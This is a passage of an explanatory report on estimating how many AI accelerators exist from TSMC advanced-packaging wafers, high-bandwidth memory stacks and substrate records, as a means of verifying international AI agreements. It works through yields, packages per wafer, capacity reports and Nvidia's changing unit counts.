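# Counting AI accelerators from advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory records

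## What happens between a finished wafer and a finished AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for artificial-intelligence work in data centers. In nearly all the leading models, the manufacturer joins one or more computing chips and several blocks of very fast memory side by side in a single package. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the American market leader, sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, and that its Chinese rival Huawei made about 800,000.

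These are estimates because Nvidia reports sales and inventory in dollars, not chips, and outsiders know even less about Huawei. A rough figure may be enough for an investor, but a government that had signed an agreement to limit AI development would want a better one that didn't depend on the other side's word. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. They argue that hidden data centers may be hard to find and that many small ones can increasingly work together as one, while the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor. Under their scheme, inspectors first establish how many chips exist at some date, either from declarations and site visits or by monitoring factories, and then keep monitoring those chips. If the first declaration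 omits a warehouse of accelerators, later totals based on it will also be wrong, so inspectors need a way to work out the total without relying on the declaration.

### From wafer to package

Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, is a good example. Its production begins at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints circuits on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimeters wide. Each wafer is cut into rectangles called dies, and a die that does the computing is a logic die. Epoch AI points out that "chip" can mean either a single die or the whole packaged device, which can lead to miscounts because one B200 contains two logic dies. Here, one accelerator means one finished package.

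*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (2024), by the Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong, describes a package with two logic dies and eight sites for memory. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print, and together they have more than 1,600 square millimeters of silicon. The analysis firm TechInsights independently examined a package from a B200 server and found two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight memory stacks from the Korean company SK hynix (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025).

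Printing the wafer is the front end of chipmaking, and everything after that is the back end. The back end starts with testing the dies and sawing the wafer apart, which takes one to four weeks according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The share of dies that pass, called the yield, is typically 50 to 85 percent on the most advanced production lines and falls as dies get larger. The dies that pass may then be shipped far away for packaging. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reported that Blackwell chips printed in Arizona would still travel to Taiwan because all of TSMC's plants for packaging them were there.

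Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. Moving data fast enough between a stack and a logic die takes thousands of tiny wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board can provide. The two therefore sit close together on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. Joining dies this way is called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is roughly the order of the assembly steps.

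CoWoS comes in several forms. The older form, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer, which can be up to about 2,700 square millimeters, according to TSMC's *CoWoS* page. TSMC recommends other versions, including CoWoS-L, for larger interposers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in January 2025 that Blackwell would use "largely CoWoS-L", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

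*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by TSMC engineers, describes the CoWoS-L process step by step. TSMC starts with a blank carrier wafer and builds vertical conductors on it. Among these it places small, already tested pieces of silicon that will act as bridges between neighboring dies. It then fills the gaps with molding compound, polishes the surface flat and lays wiring over it. The result is a wafer-sized sheet of interposers with no computing circuits on it. This sheet is a packaging wafer, and counting packaging wafers is different from counting logic wafers.

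TSMC then joins the logic dies and the HBM for the first time, bonding both to the sheet through microscopic solder bumps. It seals them in, adds wiring and larger bumps underneath, and saws the sheet into modules. The number of modules per sheet, or packages per wafer, converts a count of packaging wafers into a count of accelerators. Each module then goes onto a substrate, the layered board that connects the package to the circuit board below, and gets a lid or a stiffening ring. The engineers' test piece had three logic dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer of 43 by 58 millimeters, with more than ten bridges inside it.

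Epoch AI estimates that it takes about eight weeks from the start of packaging to the end of final testing. A failure along the way is expensive because the dies and memory already attached are scrapped with the package. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, and failures are somewhat more common in CoWoS-L.

Nvidia owns hardly any of this production chain. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers; SK hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of its memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembling, testing and packaging the final products. Nvidia sometimes buys memory and substrates directly. A B200 and its parts therefore pass between several companies, and each handover presumably leaves an order, a delivery note and an invoice.

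A finished wafer can therefore be a long way from a finished accelerator. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished products, as much as it held in finished ones. Epoch AI guesses from the length of each step that about 70 percent of the unfinished accelerators had reached packaging, and that the rest were logic dies with no memory attached. A company can also deliberately keep such dies for much longer, in a stockpile known as a die bank. Anyone who estimated the number of accelerators from logic wafers alone would count all of these as finished.

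### Where to count

An analyst could in principle count accelerators at any of these steps. Counting is easier at a chokepoint, a step that nearly all accelerators pass through and few firms perform, because there are fewer places to look and fewer other products to subtract. How well a step works for counting depends on four properties.

*Coverage* is the share of all accelerators that go through the step. The count misses any that bypass it, and you can't tell from the count alone that they are missing. Epoch AI estimates that virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS. HBM coverage has at least one large exception, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory.

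*Exclusivity* is the share of a step's output that ends up in accelerators. It is lowest for wafers, because the lines that print Nvidia's dies also print processors for phones. Apple alone probably takes more of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers than the four big American accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) combined. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 those four used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, 87 percent of its CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of the world's HBM by value.

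Suppose an inspector knows the total output of each step exactly, and knows how much other customers took to within 10 percent. The 10 percent is invented for this example, but the shares below come from Epoch AI. Other customers took 90 of every 100 advanced logic wafers, give or take 9, so accelerators took between 1 and 19, a range too wide to be much use. Other uses took 13 of every 100 CoWoS wafers, give or take 1.3, so accelerators took between about 86 and 88.

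Epoch AI calculated those shares by working back from estimated chip sales to the parts. An inspector would work from parts to chips, so the shares alone cannot prove that the inspector's method works. The remaining 13 percent of CoWoS includes demand from designers Epoch AI does not track, idle capacity and error, according to its *FAQ*. Some of those untracked designers, such as Meta and Microsoft, also make accelerators, so the true share of CoWoS used for accelerators may be higher than 87 percent.

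The next property is *a stable number of inputs per accelerator*. The number is fixed within a model, so every B200 has eight HBM stacks, but it varies between models. The roadmap that Tirumala and Wong presented shows six memory sites on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and twelve on the planned Rubin Ultra. Eight million stacks would fill one million Blackwell packages, or about 1.33 million Hopper packages if every site were used. The inspector therefore has to know the product mix (each model's share of the total) and allow for packages that failed.

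The last requirement is *good records*. Someone must record the quantities when the work happens, in units that convert to accelerators, and the inspector must be able to see the records. Little of this information is public. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports, which put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately. The companies' internal records must be far more detailed, or they could not bill their customers.

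Scarce packaging capacity helps outside observers a little, because a plant running at full capacity produces roughly as much as it can, so they can estimate its output from its capacity. CoWoS capacity still seems scarce. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, described it as "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). As the headline notes, OSATs, which are independent companies that package and test chips for others, are also expanding, so inspectors will have several companies to visit instead of one. For example, Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to provide TSMC with advanced packaging and testing in Arizona, according to *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (TrendForce, 2026).

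### The nuclear precedent

Arms control has faced a similar problem with plutonium. A country that gives up its weapons program declares how much plutonium it made, and other countries wonder whether it kept some back. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed that inspectors first ask for the reactors' operating records and compare them with uranium mining and purchases, fuel fabrication, electricity use, and reprocessing. But "all records can be falsified", Fetter wrote, and a group that knew the plant intimately could invent a consistent false history.

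Fetter proposed examining the reactor itself. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, but some neutrons instead strike permanent parts of the core, such as the graphite that slows them down. There they turn traces of calcium and nickel into radioactive forms that last for tens of thousands of years. These forms build up as more neutrons pass through the graphite, so measuring them at several dozen points and feeding the results into a model of the core would give the reactor's lifetime plutonium output to within about 10 percent.

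The method has limits similar to those of chip counting. Reactors can also make tritium, another weapons material, and inspectors cannot tell from the graphite which of the two the neutrons went into, so the method fails on exclusivity. The 10 percent figure also assumes that the inspectors have honest details of the reactor's design and operation, so even this physical evidence depends on paperwork.

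However, the graphite stays in the reactor, whereas interposers, memory stacks and substrates leave the packaging plant inside the product. What remains is mostly documents: orders, machine logs, test results and invoices. A teardown like the one by TechInsights provides physical evidence of how a package is built, but not of how many exist. Packaging and memory records therefore belong with the mining and electricity records in Fetter's scheme, which inspectors would check against one another before looking for evidence that is harder to fake.

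### The proposal

This report examines the idea that records of packaging, memory and substrates can be used to work out how many accelerators a country or company has made, and that they are better for this than records of logic wafers. No single work seems to make the whole argument, though most parts of it have been published. The strongest version is as follows.

A logic die can't be used in a data center until it is packaged, and the leading designs need dense packaging with HBM alongside. Few firms can do this packaging or make HBM. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS, and Epoch AI names just three HBM makers: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Most of these plants' output goes into accelerators, so the inspector has little other production to subtract. Each accelerator model has a set number of HBM stacks and a set interposer size, which anyone who obtains a unit can check by taking it apart.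 Wafer records have none of these advantages, and they include dies that may never leave the die bank.

The inspector also gets three separate counts, from packaging wafers, memory stacks and substrates. Different companies, often in different countries, keep these records to get paid. To hide 100,000 B200s, someone would have to remove 800,000 stacks from the memory makers' records, 100,000 substrates from another supplier's and the matching packaging wafers from TSMC's, while keeping the three counts consistent.

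## How does a count of packaging wafers become a count of accelerators?

The conversion is a single multiplication:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

If 16 packages fit on each wafer and 98 percent of the packages work, 1,000 wafers become 15,680 accelerators. At that rate, someone hiding 100,000 B200s would have to hide about 6,400 packaging wafers.

All three numbers take some work to find. The number of packages per wafer depends on the accelerator model, and yield depends partly on how long TSMC has been making that model. Outsiders have to estimate the number of wafers.

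### Three kinds of interposer

The original process, CoWoS-S, uses a silicon interposer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a supply-chain study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the steps. TSMC etches deep holes partway through a blank silicon wafer and fills them with copper. These copper columns will later carry power and signals between the chips above and the board below. TSMC then lays several levels of copper wiring over the wafer and finishes with tiny copper pillars tipped with solder. This work resembles front-end chipmaking, but the interposer contains only wires and no transistors.

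The later steps closely resemble those of CoWoS-L. Once TSMC has attached the dies and memory stacks to the pillars and sealed them in, it turns the wafer over and grinds the back until the interposer is about 0.1 millimeters thick. This exposes the lower ends of the copper columns, where the larger solder bumps go. The interposer wafer and the packaging wafer are therefore the same wafer at different stages, so an inspector who has records from both stages should compare them rather than add them together.

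Silicon interposers are hard to make very large. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 square millimeters) at once, called the reticle limit. TSMC gets around it by printing several adjoining areas whose wires meet at the edges. But a wide, thin sheet of silicon can crack or peel during assembly (Patel, Xie and Wong, *AI Capacity Constraints*, 2023).

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of organic material and copper wiring. It costs less, but the wires can't be as dense. Patel and colleagues believe that AMD first designed its MI300 accelerator for CoWoS-R and moved to CoWoS-S because of warping and heat. CoWoS-L is a compromise. It uses silicon bridges only where the design needs the densest wiring, so the interposer can be made larger without one large piece of silicon.

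The CoWoS variant can help an inspector identify the product. Nvidia uses CoWoS-S for its Hopper generation and CoWoS-L for Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. A record showing only the customer and the variant would separate most of Nvidia's Hopper wafers from its Blackwell wafers. It would help less with other designers if, as Epoch AI assumes, AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all use CoWoS-S.

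### How many packages fit

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer from the size of the interposer. It lays out the logic dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimeters for each stack, and calculates how many of the resulting rectangles fit on a 300-millimeter wafer, excluding the edge. The estimates below use the same method but are not Epoch AI's. They assume that the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable, as Epoch AI does for logic wafers, and that each interposer has a 1-millimeter border around its chips.

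The H100, the best-known Hopper model, has a logic die of 814 square millimeters and six memory sites, according to Patel and colleagues. A die of that area could measure 26 by 31 millimeters. With a column of three memory stacks on each side, the arrangement is 48 millimeters wide and 33 millimeters tall. The border brings the interposer to 50 by 35 millimeters, or 1,750 square millimeters. This estimate is close to the 1,700 square millimeters that Wccftech reported for a TSMC interposer with room for six stacks.

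The usable part of the wafer is about 67,900 square millimeters, the area of almost 39 such interposers. Fewer fit because rectangles leave gaps around the rim of a circle and have to line up so that a saw can cut between them. The best grid holds 28 interposers, in eight rows of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1.

A Blackwell package has eight memory stacks and two dies of about 800 square millimeters each. If the dies sit edge to edge in a block 31 millimeters wide and 52 tall, with four stacks down each side, the interposer is about 55 by 54 millimeters, including the border. The best grid on the wafer then has rows of 3, 5, 5 and 3, so 16 interposers fit.

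Prices give a rough check on this number. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, and its *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the advanced packaging for one B200 at about $1,100. Dividing the wafer price by the packaging cost gives about 15.5 packages per wafer. The two figures come from separate analyses that may make different assumptions, so the close match could be partly luck.

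Small errors in the interposer's dimensions can matter because each wafer holds a whole number of packages. If the Blackwell interposer measured 58 by 56 millimeters, only 14 would fit on a wafer, and a count based on 16 would be 14 percent too high. An inspector could determine the right number by taking one accelerator apart and measuring its interposer, or by looking at a single packaging wafer.

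The number of packages per wafer will also keep falling as packages grow. TSMC (2026) says it is now producing packages with interposers 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans a version of 14 times the limit for 2028. A wafer can hold nine square interposers of the first size and two of the second, though three of the second could fit if they were long and narrow. A plant that went from 70,000 wafers a month of Blackwell-sized packages to 130,000 of the 5.5-reticle kind would increase its output only from about 1.12 million packages a month to 1.17 million, before yield losses. Each package would hold far more silicon, but wafer growth would be a very poor measure of accelerator growth.

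Wafers may eventually stop being the right unit. Chen and Chen report in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* that TSMC has tentatively planned a packaging line that uses rectangular panels, with mass production in the first half of 2029. The geometry would be simpler, but inspectors would have to count panels separately.

### A worked example

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or about 59 percent of TSMC's supply. Epoch AI derived this share, like its others, from sales, so converting it into a count of accelerators cannot test the method. The conversion does show how much each unknown affects the count.

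Suppose an inspector knows the exact number of wafers but not which models Nvidia made. The table applies the estimates of 28 and 16 packages per wafer to three possible mixes of models, at the low and high ends of Epoch AI's yield range for CoWoS-S.

| Wafers used for Blackwell-class packages | Average packages per wafer | Accelerators at 95% yield | Accelerators at 99% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
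| None | 28 | 10.0 million | 10.5 million |
| Half | 22 | 7.9 million | 8.2 million |
| All | 16 | 5.7 million | 6.0 million |

Changing the mix of models moves the total by more than 4 million, while changing the yield moves it by less than half a million. To improve the count, an inspector should therefore focus on finding out which models were made from the wafers.

Even the lowest total is above the 4.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025. Some of the gap is unsold production, including around 700,000 H200s, a Hopper model, in stock at year-end. The true mix was probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, since Epoch AI estimates that the B300, a Blackwell model, alone made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter.

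The average number of packages per wafer also depends on whether the mix refers to wafers or to accelerators. If half of the *wafers* go to each type, the average is 22. If half of the *accelerators* are of each type, Blackwell takes more than half of the wafers because its packages are larger, and the average falls to about 20.4. An analyst who applied sales shares from a market report to wafers would overstate the total by about 8 percent, which is more than the whole yield range in the table.

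Yields look high for products in steady production. In May 2026, TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen said that yields of the 5.5-reticle CoWoS had passed 98 percent (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, another vice president, Jun He, gave a similar figure for several customers' AI products and said that some reached 99 percent (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*). TSMC has an interest in quoting high yields, particularly while Intel is trying to win packaging customers. But a true yield of 90 percent rather than 98 would lower the count by only about 8 percent.

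New designs can have lower yields. Early Blackwell packages had a design flaw that reduced yields, and Nvidia reportedly fixed it by changing the chip's upper wiring layers, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that failed packages added about $1,000 to the cost of each working B200, with a range of $420 to $1,700. A failed package wastes about $2,900 of memory, $1,100 of packaging and $900 of logic dies. Waste of $1,000 per working unit therefore implies that roughly one package in six failed, a yield of 83 percent. The ends of Epoch AI's range imply yields of 92 and 74 percent. An inspector who assumed a yield of 98 percent when the true yield was 83 percent would overstate production by 18 percent.

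With full access to TSMC's packaging records, an inspector might not need either estimate, because a plant presumably counts the good modules of each product before shipping them. The inspector could then use the formula to check that the wafers should yield about as many modules as the plant recorded. Outside analysts don't have that count and usually start from the plant's capacity, which is a less direct measure.

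### Capacity and output

Capacity is the number of wafers TSMC's packaging lines could process each month if they were full. Epoch AI compiled the following year-end figures from industry reports.

| End of | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 |

The last row is now out of date. In December 2024, TrendForce (2024) relayed a newspaper's forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES later projected 88,000, and Chen and Chen projected about 100,000. Tiger Brokers' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley then raised its estimate from 100,000 to at least 120,000 to 130,000, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited Taiwan to secure capacity for the company's next-generation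 Rubin chips.

More recent reports center on 130,000. In June 2026 TrendForce (2026) cited 120,000 to 140,000 for TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 for outside packagers. In July equipment makers said that TSMC had planned 110,000 for the end of the year but would pass 130,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report from September, also gives 130,000, rising to 260,000 by 2028.

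These reports are less independent than they look. Eastmoney republished a DIGITIMES story, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), which DIGITIMES published in English the same day, gives much the same account. Most of the other figures also come from unnamed suppliers or investors, who may well talk to the same people.

TSMC's own statements offer a better check, though they give growth rates rather than wafer counts. Chang and Chao reported that B.Z. Tien, a TSMC vice president, said advanced packaging capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027. Starting from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, that rate gives at least 126,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027. The 2026 figure fits the newer estimates much better than the old range of 90,000 to 110,000. Tien's rate also covers SoIC, a process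 for stacking dies, so CoWoS alone could be growing faster or slower.

The revision changes estimates of production in 2026. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 100,000 over the year, TSMC could package about 1.02 million wafers. If it rises to 130,000, the total could be 1.2 million. At 16 packages per wafer, the difference is almost 3 million packages, though it would be smaller with larger packages because fewer fit on each wafer.

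A year-end figure is also a poor guide to the whole year when capacity is growing this fast. Multiplying the monthly figure for the end of 2025 by twelve gives 840,000 wafers. Assuming a steady rise through the year gives about 645,000, which is also the total implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia and Nvidia's share. Timing causes another error because analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafer starts, according to Epoch AI. Packaging and testing take about eight weeks, so the accelerators finished in 2025 came from wafers started roughly between early November 2024 and early November 2025. Assuming the same steady rise, about 9 percent fewer wafers were started in that period than in calendar year 2025, a larger error than the usual uncertainty about yield.

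All of this assumes that the packaging lines are full, and they may not be. In 2025 Chen and Chen reported that TSMC was using only 60 percent of its CoWoS capacity, perhaps because it had expanded faster than orders or because customers had temporarily cut back. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 or 99 percent of supply around the start of 2025 and between 83 and 86 percent in each of the three later quarters. The 60 percent figure is a supply-chain rumor, and Epoch AI's figures depend on estimates of sales and capacity. For the third quarter of 2025, when capacity was roughly 175,000 wafers, the difference between 60 and 86 percent amounts to more than 700,000 Blackwell packages.

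A single average can also hide large differences between packaging lines. Epoch AI points to industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed scarce. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said that Nvidia would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. The equipment presumably packages nothing while TSMC converts it.

Capacity is probably a better guide to output in 2026, because demand has caught up with it again. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply. However, TSMC's Jun He said in August that the company was "getting very close" to meeting demand, according to TrendForce. If TSMC does catch up, idle lines will again make capacity overstate output.

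Each customer's share of capacity is also changing. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, because AI agents are increasing demand for processors. If these are general-purpose server processors, they use packaging wafers without producing any accelerators, and an inspector would have to subtract those wafers. An inspector who relied on the previous year's shares would then count too many accelerators.

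### Packages or dies

Even with a perfect production record, a comparison with other figures can be off by a factor of two if people disagree about what counts as one accelerator. Nvidia has twice changed how it counts them.

Nvidia originally counted each Blackwell package as one GPU, or graphics processing unit, the usual name for its accelerators, so it called a server rack with 72 packages an NVL72. In March 2025 Huang told Nvidia's annual conference that "we call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong", according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. From Rubin onward, Nvidia would count each die as a GPU. It therefore named the first Rubin rack the NVL144, although the rack would still have 72 packages, as *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) explained.

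Nvidia then dropped the idea. When it presented the Rubin rack in detail, it called the rack NVL72 again and counted each package as one GPU, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

The change gave at least one label, NVL576, two meanings. In 2025 the label meant a single rack of Rubin Ultra, a later model, with 144 packages of four dies each. In March 2026 Jon Peddie Research (2026) described the same type of rack as having 144 GPUs, while SemiAnalysis (2026) listed NVL576 as a system of several racks. If the number now counts packages, the new NVL576 has 576 packages, four times as many as the system announced in 2025.

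Sales claims have the same problem. At the March 2025 conference, Huang compared the 1.3 million Hopper GPUs that the four largest American cloud companies bought in 2024 with the 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs they had already bought in 2025. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) puts the number of packages at 1.8 million. Hopper has one die per package, so purchases rose 38 percent in packages and 177 percent in dies.

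Sometimes the unit, die or package, has to be inferred. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs and expected to sell 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). Six million packages would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of all the accelerators Nvidia sold in 2025, so the figure almost certainly counts dies. At two dies per package, the six million shipped would be about three million packages, and the 20 million forecast about 10 million.

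Halving the number of dies won't always work, though. Patel, Xie and Nishball reported that Nvidia also planned a version of the B300 with one die per package. Two of those packages mounted on one module would have as many dies as an ordinary B300 but twice as many packages.

The package is the natural unit for a count based on packaging wafers because each piece cut from the wafer usually becomes one package. But Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have two interposers on one substrate, since a single interposer would be almost eight times the reticle limit. The formula would then count each Rubin Ultra twice unless the inspector divided the result by two. A declaration of packaging output should therefore state, for each model, how many dies and how many interposers are in one finished package.

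## How does a count of memory stacks become a count of accelerators?

An inspector who counts memory doesn't have to measure an interposer. It is enough to know how many stacks each package holds:

accelerators = stacks attached × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

If TSMC attaches 800,000 stacks to B200 packages, eight to a package, and 98 percent of the packages work, it gets 98,000 accelerators. Making 100,000 at that yield takes about 816,000 stacks, because the stacks in failed packages are lost. If early Blackwell yields were as low as 83 percent, making 100,000 accelerators took about 964,000 stacks.

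The memory makers know how many stacks they shipped, but not how many TSMC attached. Some stacks go into other products and some sit in a warehouse, so an inspector who starts from shipments has to subtract both.

### How a stack is made

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. The maker prints memory dies on a wafer, etches thousands of holes into them and fills the holes with metal. The resulting wires, called through-silicon vias, carry data up and down the stack. The maker then grinds the wafer very thin, tests the dies and stacks good ones, usually eight or twelve, with solder bumps between them. A base die at the bottom passes signals between the memory above and the interposer below. After a final test, the stack is ready for the packaging plant. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that this assembly work, as well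 as the memory itself, increasingly limits how much HBM the industry can produce.

Many dies and some stacks fail during production. These losses don't affect a count of finished stacks, but an estimate that starts from memory wafers requires the number of dies per wafer, the die yield, the stack height and the stacking yield. As with CoWoS, capacity can overstate output. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) put SK hynix's capacity for through-silicon vias at 150,000, presumably wafers a month. But in June 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that SK hynix had moved some HBM capacity to ordinary memory because its newest product was late.

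Each stack has exactly one base die, so base die records provide an extra check on the number of stacks. SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E but uses TSMC's logic process for HBM4, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*. SK hynix therefore can't have made more HBM4 stacks than the number of base dies TSMC delivered to it. Anyone who deleted stacks from SK hynix's records would also have to delete base dies from TSMC's. However, TSMC also keeps the packaging records, so the memory and packaging counts would both depend partly on TSMC.

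EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Chinese companies are only starting to produce HBM.

### How much memory each accelerator has

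The following table gives the usual configuration of eight accelerators.

| Accelerator | Stacks | Gigabytes per stack | Gigabytes per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 24 | 141 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4 | 24 | 96 |

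The H200's six stacks hold 144 gigabytes, of which Nvidia makes 141 available. Only five of the H100's six memory sites hold working stacks, and a piece of blank silicon fills the sixth. An inspector who counted six stacks from a photograph would divide the total number of stacks by six instead of five and miss one H100 in six.

Every accelerator in the table except the Hopper models and Trainium2 has eight stacks, but memory capacity varies much more. The B300 has 1.6 times as many stacks as the H100 and 3.6 times as much memory. If an inspector doesn't know which of the two a company built, 8 million stacks could correspond to between 1 million and 1.6 million accelerators, and 288 million gigabytes to between 1 million and 3.6 million.

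The next table gives the same comparison for other pairs of models. Each entry is the factor by which a count could be wrong if the inspector assumed one model and the factory had made the other. The wafer figures use estimates of 28 Hopper and 16 Blackwell packages per wafer.

| Models confused | Counting stacks | Counting packaging wafers | Counting gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and B300 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 3.6 |
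| H200 and B300 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 2.04 |
| B200 and B300 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Stack counts are at least as accurate as wafer counts in every row of the table. They are less accurate than they otherwise are when the designer is uncertain, because a Trainium2 has half as many stacks as a B300. An inspector therefore also has to know how many stacks each customer received.

With counts of both wafers and stacks, an inspector can work out the product mix instead of assuming it. A thousand packaging wafers make either 28,000 H200s, which need 168,000 stacks, or 16,000 Blackwell packages, which need 128,000. If the records show 1,000 wafers and 148,000 stacks, half of the wafers must have gone to each type, and the total is 22,000 accelerators before yield losses.

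This calculation is sensitive to mistakes, though. If the stack count is 5 percent too high, the inspector will conclude that 69 percent of the wafers were for H200s and overstate the total by 10 percent. If the wafers were for three accelerator models instead of two, the two counts no longer give a single answer. An inspector who has used the stack count to find the mix also can't use it to check the wafer count, because any pair of counts within the possible range will fit some mix.

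### Shorter stacks

Gigabytes have become an even worse unit in 2026, because accelerator designers are changing the height of the stacks. SK hynix told investors in October that some customers were moving from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). HBM is scarce, and the same amount of memory makes more stacks if each is shorter, so the customers can build more accelerators.

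A twelve-high stack of the memory dies used in a B300 holds 36 gigabytes, and an eight-high stack holds 24. The 288 million gigabytes in the example would make 8 million twelve-high stacks or 12 million eight-high stacks. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for 1 million or 1.5 million accelerators. An inspector who knew the gigabytes but still assumed twelve-high stacks after a switch to eight-high would miss a third of the accelerators. In practice the error would probably be smaller, since SK hynix said that newer dies with more capacity would make up much of the lost capacity.

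A count of stacks avoids this mistake only while the number of stacks per package stays the same. The number for Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans to release in 2027, has already risen from 12 on the 2024 roadmap to 16, with a terabyte of memory. By August 2026 Nvidia was reportedly testing versions with fewer stacks and as little as 192 gigabytes (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, then reported a move to eight-high stacks. Eight stacks of 24 gigabytes each would give 192 gigabytes. If Nvidia sold an eight-stack version, an inspector still dividing by 16 would count only half the accelerators.

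Memory can also vary within a product that is shipping. *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the standard Rubin kept its 288 gigabytes but the version sold in groups of eight lost 300 gigabytes per group. That is about 37 gigabytes per accelerator, or roughly one stack. Nvidia could have left out a stack or used eight smaller stacks, and only a teardown or the purchase records would show which.

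### From revenue to stacks

Outsiders rarely see a count of stacks or even of gigabytes. They see revenue, and usually only part of it. Epoch AI therefore estimates the size of the HBM market in each quarter from one company's sales:

world HBM revenue = one company's HBM revenue ÷ its market share

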